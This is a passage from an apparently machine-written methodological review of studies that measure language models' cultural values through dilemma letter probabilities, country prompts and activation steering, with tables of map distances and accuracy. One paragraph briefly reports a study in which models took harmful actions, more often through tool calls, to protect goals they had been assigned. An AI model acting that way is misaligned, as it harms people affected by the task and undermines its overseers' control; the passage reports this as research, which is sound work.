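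Full replies differ in quality more than two short options do, so the effect on the dilemmas is probably smaller. It is also easy to measure: several writers could reword both options without changing the actions they describe, and the researchers could compare the scores. A second test would remove the situation and show the model only the two options. If the model still assigns a higher probability to the positive-pole option, the wording or the action itself is raising that probability, regardless of the situation.

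### Whether further out means more accurate

Dang and Masud conclude that dilemmas "achieve a more accurate positioning". If accuracy means closeness to human survey data, the shift in the models' default positions is evidence against this. Qwen and Gemma were already more secular than every country's average, so any further shift in that direction moved them further from every country on that axis.

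Dang and Masud also say that replacing a short country prompt with a detailed profile brought the models closer to the target country more consistently with dilemmas than with direct questions. But they report direct-question distances only for Qwen. The comparison also tests how well a model follows a profile that already lists the country's survey answers, so it can't show which method locates the model's own default position more accurately.

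Accuracy could instead mean closeness to the model's underlying values, which direct questions supposedly hide. The shift outward under dilemmas can't establish this either, because slanted options or the lack of a middle option would produce the same shift. Nor does the idea of hidden values clearly predict an outward shift. Stated preferences often lean towards socially desirable answers, which for a chat model are probably tolerant ones, so direct questions might be expected to place it further out than dilemmas do.

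The later paper drops the phrase and calls the dilemma positions "more discriminative". The distances don't support this for Qwen and Gemma. Their default distances to each of the four countries differ by less than 0.1 units, so the two models must be at almost the same point on the map. They may have very similar values, or they may both choose the positive pole with near certainty in most dilemmas, which would push them towards the same corner and hide any difference between them.

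Human answers to the same dilemmas would also help explain why models land further out. If people also land further out with dilemmas than with direct questions, the dilemmas cause at least part of the displacement. If people stay near their survey positions and only the models move, the explanation must involve something specific to the models, such as refusals, overconfident letter probabilities or preferences that direct questions fail to record.

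## How country prompts and activation steering move the score

Researchers can also test the probing score by intervening on the model. If the score measures cultural values, prompting the model to answer as a person from India should move the score towards India's position on the map, and an intervention aimed at one axis should not change the score on the other. Dang and colleagues tried country prompts and activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations.

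### Country prompts

The short prompt told the model only that it was a person born and living in a named country. It brought the model significantly closer to that country in 1 of 12 model-country pairs, Gemma with Denmark, and by only 0.23 map units. Llama moved slightly away from India (by 0.13) and Mexico (by 0.15). Both 95% intervals exclude zero, but Dang and colleagues tested only for movement towards the country, so these shifts don't count as significant.

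Larger models answering survey questions rather than dilemmas can also respond weakly to a country's name. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to answer the map's survey questions as the average person from various countries. Its answers consistently fell short of the countries' real positions.

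The detailed prompt, which added the profile of a typical citizen, brought Gemma significantly closer to all four countries, by 0.88 units (Mexico) to 1.87 units (Vietnam). Qwen moved significantly closer only to India, by 1.19. Llama had no significant change, and its largest gain was 0.27.

Gemma's result shows that the score can respond to stated values, which is a minimum requirement. But the profile states the answers being tested, so the score could have changed just because Gemma followed instructions. A model that followed the Danish profile perfectly could still fail to match Denmark, because the profile is wrong about happiness.

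A better test would leave the relevant answer out of the profile. Abels and colleagues built profiles of individual respondents from the map's survey items, then used them to predict answers to other World Values Survey questions in ten countries. The profiles gave smaller errors than country prompts for most pairs of model and country, and the gains were largest in countries such as Ghana. So a profile can help a model predict answers the profile doesn't include. Researchers could test this on the dilemmas by removing the statement about God from the profile and measuring only the dilemmas about God. They could also check whether the Indian profile brings a model closer to India than the Mexican profile does.

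### How activation steering works

Steering adds a vector to a layer's activations, which are the numbers the layer computes for each token. To find this vector, Dang and colleagues ran the model on each training dilemma followed by the positive-pole option, and again on the same dilemma followed by the other option. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged the differences over $n$ dilemmas:

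$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i^+ - a_i^-), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the layer's normal activation, $h'$ is the steered activation and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. Subtraction removes much of what the two texts share, such as the situation. The average keeps whatever distinguishes positive-pole options from the others, which could include tone or length as well as values.

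To choose the layers, the researchers steered one layer at a time at a strength of 0.2 and measured the change in P on the training dilemmas. They kept the four layers with the largest effect in each model: 16 to 19 of Qwen's 36, 12 to 15 of Gemma's 34, and 8, 9, 11 and 12 of Llama's 28. Gemma responded most on petition signing, with a reported change close to 2.0. A change in P can't exceed 1, so this figure must be on another scale, and if that is the survey scale, Gemma moved from one end to the other.

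### Steering combined with prompts

Dang and colleagues then combined steering with country prompts, apparently using the detailed profiles. They tested two versions of the steering vector for each of the 12 pairs, and 22 of the 24 combinations brought the model significantly closer to the target country. The table shows the distances for the vector derived from the dilemmas without a country prompt.

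| Model and condition | Denmark | Vietnam | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, default | 1.71 | 1.80 | 2.45 | 2.65 |
| Llama, profile | 1.68 | 1.53 | 2.20 | 2.76 |
| Llama, prompt and steering | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.86 | 2.05 |
| Qwen, default | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.59 | 3.81 |
| Qwen, profile | 2.03 | 2.87 | 2.40 | 3.48 |
| Qwen, prompt and steering | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, default | 2.14 | 3.05 | 3.66 | 3.90 |
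| Gemma, profile | 1.19 | 1.18 | 2.55 | 3.02 |
| Gemma, prompt and steering | 1.63 | 1.67 | 0.75 | 1.60 |

The profile alone barely moved Qwen towards Mexico, but adding steering brought it to only 0.59 units away. Llama moved much less.

The significance tests compare each combination with the default model, not with the profile alone, so they don't show what steering added. For Gemma, the profile alone came closer to Denmark and Vietnam than the combination in the table did.

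The researchers also chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to the target country. To find it, they extracted a preliminary vector from 180 training dilemmas and tried strengths from 0 to 0.6 on the other 120. They then recalculated the vector from all 300 training dilemmas and measured the result on 300 separate test dilemmas, so that the method was not fitted to the dilemmas used to evaluate it.

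The steering test is still partly circular. The researchers selected layers because they change P, so a change in P isn't independent evidence that the score measures values. They also tuned the steering strength against the same country position they later used to judge success. This gave steering an advantage over the prompts, which had no setting to tune. The training and test dilemmas came from the same generator and used the same template, so a vector that captured a shared wording pattern would work on both sets.

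Steering could also bring Qwen and Gemma closer to most countries just by making their choices less certain, because both models start far out on the map. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the movement comes from disturbing the model, whatever the direction, but Dang and colleagues report no such control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tested a random vector at two strengths in the open model OLMo. It lowered the outcome of interest by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points, although the intended vector had far larger effects. Disturbance alone is unlikely to explain how Qwen came within 0.63 units of four different countries, but it could account for part of the movement.

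A steering vector can also work without representing a cultural value inside the model. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen for traits such as formality and politeness. Vectors from two extraction methods often pointed in very different directions, and in one case in nearly opposite ones, but the steered texts differed little on the target trait. They explain mathematically that many changes to a layer's activations have almost no effect on the output, so adding such a change to a working vector gives another that works equally well. The nearly opposite vectors might instead have produced similar texts because neither had much effect at the strengths tested.

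### Movement on the other axis

Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues call this latent entanglement and measure it with a ratio,

$$E = \frac{|\Delta_{unintended}|}{|\Delta_{intended}|},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in a map coordinate. If steering towards Self-Expression moves a model 1 unit on that axis and 0.8 on the Secular-Rational axis, $E$ is 0.8. A value of 0 means the other coordinate did not change.

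| Model and condition | All dilemmas | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, steering alone | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama, steering alone | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, steering alone | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gemma, prompt and steering | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Llama, prompt and steering | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Qwen, prompt and steering | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

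These side effects are large. If both vectors have a ratio of 0.77 and push the two coordinates in the same direction, their paths across the map are only about 15 degrees apart, whereas independent control would need 90. Gemma's failure to reach Denmark shows the problem in practice. It had to become less secular and more self-expressive, but the combined intervention made it less secular and also less self-expressive, which moved it away from Denmark on that second axis.

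Dang and Masud consider the coupling a "critical validation" of their map. They cite the correlation of 0.474 between the axes across countries and conclude that the models have absorbed this human relationship as a single feature. The later paper says only that the coupling is not necessarily an artifact. Dang and Masud's conclusion is plausible, since models learn from text written by people whose values go together in this way.

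The correlation measures how closely countries' positions on the two axes go together, while the entanglement ratio compares how far one model moves on each axis after an intervention. Rescaling an axis changes the ratio but not the correlation. The ratio also ignores the direction of each movement, so a model that became more self-expressive and less secular could have the same ratio as one that became more of both.

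The closest human equivalent to the models' ratios is a regression slope, the average difference on one axis that goes with a one-unit difference on the other. If countries are equally spread out on both axes, a correlation of 0.474 gives a slope of 0.474, well below the models' 0.72 to 0.81. If one axis has 1.6 times the spread of the other, the slope is 0.76 when predicting the axis with more spread and 0.30 when predicting the other. How closely the ratios match the human pattern therefore depends on the spread. Even a matching slope wouldn't show that changing a country's values on one axis changes them on the other.

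The ratio also depends on where the axes point, because a movement that is diagonal on one version of the map can run along a single axis on another. In *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?*, Kaasa and Minkov (2022) reproduced Inglehart's dimensions from the survey data and rotated their own dimensions by various angles to align them with other models of culture.

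A simpler explanation for the coupling is that the two steering vectors overlap. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, extracted vectors for four values, including social justice and concern for future generations, from questions about climate change. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the cosine similarities between vectors were between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Steering towards one value then also pushes the model towards the others.

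Pan and colleagues corrected for the overlap by subtracting part of the other vectors. For example, if two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.75, adding $2.29\,v_X - 1.71\,v_Y$ produces movement along $v_X$ but not along $v_Y$. In the same 3-billion-parameter Llama that Dang and colleagues used, the correction raised the difference between intended and unintended effects from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. Pan and colleagues' vectors may overlap for a reason that doesn't apply to Dang and colleagues' vectors, because Pan and colleagues compared prompts that emphasised a value with neutral prompts, while Dang and colleagues compared opposite options. Publishing the cosine similarity of Dang and colleagues' two cultural vectors and repeating their experiment with this correction would show how much the overlap matters.

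The shared component might strengthen or weaken the model's existing preferences rather than reflect cultural values. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector to favour correct answers in the version of Gemma-3-4B without chat tuning. The vector gave more help to whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. All three models in the cultural papers seem to favour the positive pole on both axes, so strengthening or weakening their existing preferences would shift both coordinates together. Researchers could check this with the dilemmas where the default model prefers the negative pole, because a vector for cultural values should push those answers towards the same pole as the rest.

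The dilemmas and the map calculation may also contribute. Dilemmas about abortion and homosexuality belong to different axes, but both can set personal freedom against religious or family expectations. Because all ten answers count towards both coordinates, changing only the five Self-Expression answers can still move the Secular-Rational coordinate. Reporting how steering changes each of the ten answers would separate this arithmetic effect from real changes in the Secular-Rational answers.

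A fuller test would also measure changes that the map's two coordinates don't capture. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes scoring steered texts on 67 behaviours, which can reveal such changes.

### Family, workplace and law

The same vector had different effects in the three settings. With the Self-Expression vector at a strength of 0.2, Qwen moved 0.15 units towards Self-Expression in workplace dilemmas and 0.22 towards Survival in legal ones. Its overall change was close to zero, at −0.0013. Dividing by this would give a huge entanglement ratio, so Qwen's average of 0.81 must come from other strengths or a different way of averaging. Gemma's legal results are also hard to reconcile with the table. At the same strength, Gemma moved 1.0 unit on the intended axis and 2.3 on the other, which gives a ratio of 2.3 rather than 0.77.

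The direction of these movements is also odd. Adding a vector that points towards Self-Expression should raise that coordinate, but Llama's fell by 0.17 to 0.26 units in every setting and Gemma's fell by 1.0 in legal dilemmas. Neither paper discusses this. Someone may have reversed a sign in the code or the chart. If not, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

When the researchers combined steering with prompts, scores were most likely to overshoot the target country on legal dilemmas. Qwen's score moved 110% of the distance to Vietnam's on the Self-Expression axis and 115% on the other axis. Llama's score never moved more than 53% of the distance to any country's in any setting. Dang and colleagues suggest that the profile may be more strongly linked to legal contexts than to professional ones, but say this needs a separate test. The dilemmas could also be responsible, since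 each setting has only about ten test dilemmas per survey question and a few unusual ones can have a large effect.

### The cost in general ability

Steering could also move the score by making the model worse at answering questions in general. Dang and colleagues checked for this with 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The results are averages over the four countries, and the last two columns show the two versions of the vector.

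| Model | Default | Profile | Steering alone | Combined, version 1 | Combined, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 58.5% | 59.8% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen | 73.4% | 71.9% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| Gemma | 60.8% | 56.2% | 56.4% | 53.6% | 53.0% |

Gemma's accuracy fell by up to 7.8 percentage points, and by 4.6 with the profile alone. Dang and colleagues call the trade-off mild, which seems fair for Llama and Qwen but less so for Gemma. If the questions have four options, guessing would give 25%, so Gemma lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Other kinds of steering can reduce accuracy far more. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama to sound "educational" reduced its accuracy on MMLU, the test behind Global-MMLU, from 66.1% to 24.7%.

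Qwen moved furthest towards most of the target countries while losing only about three points, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain its movement. Gemma lost enough that a comparison with random vectors seems essential.

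## Whether the score predicts what the model writes and does

Steering changed the probing score, but Dang and colleagues did not test whether it also changed the models' advice or other writing. They measured multiple-choice accuracy and how predictable the steered text was, and they acknowledge that such measures can miss damage to open-ended writing. They describe the score as a measure of "latent" preferences, which suggests that letter probabilities show a disposition that does not appear in written answers. If so, P should predict how a model behaves when it is not asked for a letter, but they did not test this either.

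### What "latent" has to mean

In machine learning, "latent" usually describes a model's internal activations, but P comes from the model's output. In psychology, researchers can't observe a latent trait directly, so they infer it from several kinds of behaviour. An extraverted person, for example, should score high on a questionnaire, seem outgoing to friends and talk a lot at parties. If these didn't correlate, a psychologist would have little reason to think the questionnaire measured extraversion.

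Dang and colleagues need the psychological meaning, because they contrast the model's latent decision-making with the surface of its text. Their claim requires two findings. First, the letter probabilities must sometimes favour a different answer from the one the model writes, since otherwise the text would already show the model's decisions. Second, where the two differ, the letter probabilities must better predict some other behaviour, such as the model's advice to a user who describes a similar dilemma.

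A researcher could test this by measuring three things for every dilemma: the probing score $P$, the share of written choices at the positive pole ($T$), and the share of advice that favours the positive pole ($B$). The partial correlation

$$r_{PB \cdot T} = \frac{r_{PB} - r_{PT}\,r_{TB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{PT}^2)(1 - r_{TB}^2)}}$$

measures the link between letters and advice that remains after accounting for the written choices. Suppose P has a correlation of 0.5 with the advice and 0.7 with the written choices, and the written choices have a correlation of 0.4 with the advice. The partial correlation is 0.34, so the letters contain information about the advice that the written choices lack. If P had a correlation of only 0.28 with the advice, the partial correlation would be zero. The letters would then predict advice only through what they share with the text.

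Dang and colleagues report no test of whether the score predicts what a model writes or does. Their survey of Vietnamese respondents can support the dilemmas as a test for people, but it can't show whether a model's answers to them predict its behavior elsewhere.

### Whether the letter matches the written answer

In *My Answer is C* (2024), Xinpeng Wang and colleagues gave six chat models 414 questions about public issues from American opinion polls. They asked each question ten times, shuffling the options, and compared the most probable first letter with the option the model chose in its written reply. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies identified the written choices with 99% accuracy.

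The most probable letter at the start of the reply did not match the written reply 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explain part of this, since the smaller model refused up to 51.4% of the questions. But in many mismatches, the reply did choose an option. In one example, the most probable letter was C, but the model wrote "Sure!" and then chose A.

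Instructing the models to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six but did not eliminate it. Showing them a solved example was less effective. When the example's answer was C, the largest Llama's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when it was instructed to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly, so the example affected the letter probabilities much more than the written answers.

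An opinion question has no correct answer, so a mismatch between readouts doesn't show which one is better. Wang and colleagues also used MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the readouts can be compared by accuracy.

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy of text | Accuracy of first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
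| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

The written answers were more accurate for every model, though only very slightly for the three from Mistral. The smallest Llama did better in text even though it refused every question in one subject, moral scenarios. These results concern knowledge rather than values, but they don't support the idea that the first letter reveals something missing from the written answer. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that when the first letter and the written answer disagreed, the written answer was also more robust to changes in the question.

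### Newer models and forced openings

These models are old, and results for newer ones vary, as the earlier comparison of Qwen3-8B and OLMo on general statements showed. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) examines models that judge which of two replies is better, including Qwen3-4B, a close relative of the Qwen model in the cultural papers. It calls the letter method a "forced read" because the method records a letter whether or not the model would have written one. The prompt asks for exactly one character, and the paper predicts that the two readouts will diverge more when a prompt invites reasoning.

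The paper also counts how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is one of the two answer tokens. This count is useful for the dilemmas too. If the software always writes the most probable token, a reply that begins with a letter begins with the letter that the forced read records. Nearly all mismatches must then come from the other replies:

$$\text{mismatch} \approx (1 - c)\,m,$$

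where $c$ is the share of dilemmas on which a letter is the most probable token and $m$ is the mismatch rate on the rest. If $c$ is 0.9 and the remaining replies disagree with the letter half the time, the overall mismatch is 5%. If $c$ is 0.3, it is 35%. Dang and colleagues could calculate $c$ from the same forward passes that gave them P.

Supplying the first words of the model's reply can make the answer-letter probabilities that follow more informative. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), this raised first-token accuracy for every model and benchmark, with an average gain of 25.9 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B. It also worked better than adding instructions to the prompt. Much of the inaccuracy of first-letter answers to knowledge questions may therefore occur because the probabilities are read when the model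 was about to write something other than a letter.

The benefit is less clear for opinions. Ahnert and colleagues tested the opening "My answer is" when they had models predict people's survey answers. On their scale from 0 to 1, the opening improved predictions for the 2017 German election by 0.069 over ordinary first-token probabilities. It made no significant difference for the 2016 American or 2025 German election, and it worsened predictions by 0.021 on American questions about social and cultural change.

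The gap between letter probabilities and written text persists, but its size depends heavily on the model and the prompt. A small gap would make P a good substitute for a written one-letter answer, but it would also weaken the claim that P reveals something hidden, because the text would contain the same choice.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that models could describe in writing a variety of opinion that was missing from their answer probabilities. They asked models to answer opinion questions as particular kinds of people. The models gave the same answer every time on more than half of the items, and their internal probabilities were also concentrated on one option. When the researchers instead asked the models to describe how answers would be distributed, the error against human survey data fell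 by more than half.

### Short choices and longer answers

Users often want reasons as well as a choice. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Inderjeet Nair and Lu Wang compared the values models express in short choices and in longer answers. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families, before and after chat tuning.

The short choices were responses to dilemmas from *DailyDilemmas*. The strength of each value was estimated with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. A value's rating rose when the model chose an action associated with it, just as a player's rating rises when their team wins. For the longer answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on their most preferred values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as stronger.

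The two rankings correlated only weakly, though chat tuning improved the correlation modestly. Among the longer answers, the rankings from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched the ranking from 5. A model's values therefore seem to depend on how much it writes, as well as on whether it answers with a choice or an argument.

Noise could explain some of this. If two measurements have reliabilities $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, where 1 means no random error, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

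$$r_{observed} = r_{true}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}.$$

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.27. Rating 301 values from choices that each involve several of them is bound to be noisy. Nair and Wang also sampled ten longer answers from each model and found that OLMo's rankings were inconsistent across them. They suggest this may explain why the model's short and long answers matched so poorly.

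### From values to actions

Shen and colleagues found a weak link between survey answers and ratings of related actions. This finding is also relevant to the probabilities of answer letters, because the researchers measured survey answers by adding up the probabilities of the options at one end of the scale. They then calculated the correlation between these totals, such as 0.7, and the model's ratings of the matching actions, such as 8.

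Most of the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, so the survey answers accounted for only 1% to 9% of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation). Some smaller models, and some that followed instructions poorly, had no significant correlation or a negative one. The highest correlations, about 0.4 (16% of the variation), came from text generated by the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. If letters generally reflected a disposition that doesn't show in text, they should have predicted the ratings better than text did.

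Poor items could have lowered the correlations for every readout, though, and rating an action is different from taking it. Shen and colleagues had found that letters usually changed more than text in response to a country prompt, so the readout that changes most with the prompt may not be the one that best predicts behaviour.

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) found that the answer letter one model chose almost always matched an action it took immediately afterwards. But the same conflict led to harmful actions more often when the response was a tool call than when it was a stated choice. The match is also weaker evidence of a lasting preference than it seems, because when the researchers inserted a letter the model was unlikely to choose, the action usually matched that letter too. The model may have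 been staying consistent with an answer already in its context.

A model can also have very consistent preferences that don't motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, repeatedly choose between pairs of outcomes, such as competing policies or saving lives in different countries. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and it correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back.

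They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations. Other language models judged pairs of texts without being shown which outcome each prompt had offered. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of decided comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%.

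The method could detect changes in quality, since texts written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons, and those written after the model was called "world-class" rather than "skilled" won 61.2%. Preferred outcomes had no effect, which is therefore good evidence that these preferences don't work as incentives. It is weaker evidence about cultural scores, which could predict the content of a reply without affecting its quality. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and others, which found that models' preferences were reflected in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

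### Predicting another task

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, tested whether cultural scores predict how well models perform a different task. Their own method, DOVE, compares texts written by models with essays, blogs and other long texts on the same topics by people in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States. A language model identifies the values in each text using a list developed from 10,676 documents. The score measures how closely the mixture of values in a model's texts matches the mixture in a country's texts.

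The researchers scored twelve models with DOVE and five other methods. They compared these scores with how well the models detected culturally harmful content on five benchmarks. They also checked how well each method's scores agreed with the other methods' scores.

| Method | What the model does | Correlation with detecting harmful content | Average correlation with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
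| DOVE | Writes long texts | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| CDEval | Chooses an option in cultural scenarios | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| World Values Survey | Answers survey questions | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| NormAd | Judges behaviour under cultural norms | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Answers opinion polls | −0.13 | −0.18 |
| NaVAB | Gives short answers | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Multiple-choice scenarios did better than survey questions, which is mildly encouraging for dilemmas, but all the correlations are low. With twelve models, a single correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Averaging over benchmarks and countries removes some noise, but the averages still depend on the same twelve models. Detecting harmful content also requires general ability, so a method could do well here by giving higher scores to more capable models.

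The last column is more relevant to the meaning of "latent". The average correlations between methods range from −0.18 to 0.06, so a model's cultural score from one method is a poor basis for predicting its score from another. If all six methods measured the same trait, models that scored high on one should usually score high on the others. The methods may be measuring different things, or some may not be measuring anything stable.

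### The case for probabilities

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) argue that probabilities can reveal judgments that don't appear in a model's answers to prompts. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher can measure these probabilities directly or quote the words and ask the model which word is likely to come next. The question tests both whether the model has learned the grammar and whether it can report on the sentence.

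Hu and Levy compared probabilities read directly from a model with the model's responses to prompts. They ran four experiments on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, using six models. Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The correlation between the two measures generally weakened as the prompts and tasks became less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy suggest treating the direct probabilities as a model's competence and its responses to prompts as its performance, which are linguists' terms for what speakers know about their language and what they produce on a particular occasion.

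Applied to values, this argument gives a good reason not to treat a refusal or a neutral reply as proof that a model has no preference. But it supports P less than it seems to, because P is itself a prompted judgment by Hu and Levy's definition. In one of their experiments, the model saw two sentences numbered 1 and 2 and had to identify the better one. They compared the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and counted this as prompting. The dilemmas use the same format, with letters instead of numbers.

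A direct measurement would use the probability of the text itself. For the religious-holidays dilemma, a researcher could compare the probabilities of two story continuations, one where an employee supports the plan and one where the employee opposes it. The earlier fill-in-the-word probes were closer to this method. But a continuation's probability also depends on what employees usually do in stories, which may be a poor guide to what a chat model would recommend.

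Grammar has correct answers, so Hu and Levy could show that direct probabilities were more accurate. There is no answer key for values, so a researcher who prefers one way of measuring a model's values has to justify it by what it predicts.

### The case against a privileged readout

Critics hold that a model's forced choice of a letter is just one of its behaviours, and no more real than the others. Wang and colleagues recommend examining the text a model writes because it better reflects how the model behaves with users. Lee and colleagues go further, arguing that multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows about values rather than its own values.

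Long texts are not inherently a better measure of a model's values either, because an essay is also a response to a prompt, and in Nair and Wang's study the order of values changed with the number of arguments. It seems more reasonable to ask which measure best predicts a particular behaviour. The evidence so far favours the critics, because none of these studies shows that answer letters consistently predict other behaviour better than written answers do. But no one has made this comparison for the cultural dilemmas, and P could still predict some kinds of advice well.

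Many uses of the score don't depend on settling this disagreement.

| Use of the score | If letters reveal a disposition | If a forced letter is one more behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing checkpoints of one model | Tracks changes in the disposition | Tracks changes in forced choices |
| Finding prompts or layers that affect a choice | Locates influences on the disposition | Locates influences on forced choices |
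| Checking software that acts on the letter | Valid | Valid, because the letter is the decision |
| Predicting advice to users | Plausible, but needs a test | Needs a test on written advice |
| Predicting actions through tools | Plausible, but needs a test | Needs a test on those actions |
| Describing the model's real values | Supported | Not supported |

Comparing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training, is one of the safest uses of the score because the researcher can keep the dilemmas and template the same. The checkpoints should still come from the same stage of training where possible. Jang and colleagues found that the models' failure to produce varied answers got worse with each stage of tuning after the initial training. If the probabilities also become more concentrated, P can change even when the preferred option stays the same. Reporting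 the number of dilemmas in which the preferred option changed, along with the average P, would help distinguish reversed preferences from more concentrated probabilities.

Some software uses the first letter a model outputs as its decision, for example to choose the better of two replies without generating an explanation. P then describes the behaviour that matters, even if the model would have chosen differently after writing out its reasons.

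Testing whether P predicts a model's advice requires a new experiment. Researchers could rewrite the 300 test dilemmas as messages from users, collect ten replies to each, and have raters who don't know P label the advice as favouring the positive pole, the negative pole or neither. The results should include replies that favour neither, because helping users weigh both sides is different from recommending an option.

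The same experiment could test steering. If steering changes the letters the model picks but not the advice it gives, then steering affects forced-choice answers without changing the values users encounter. The researchers should also report results separately for each of the ten survey questions, since P might predict advice about religion well but advice about trust badly.
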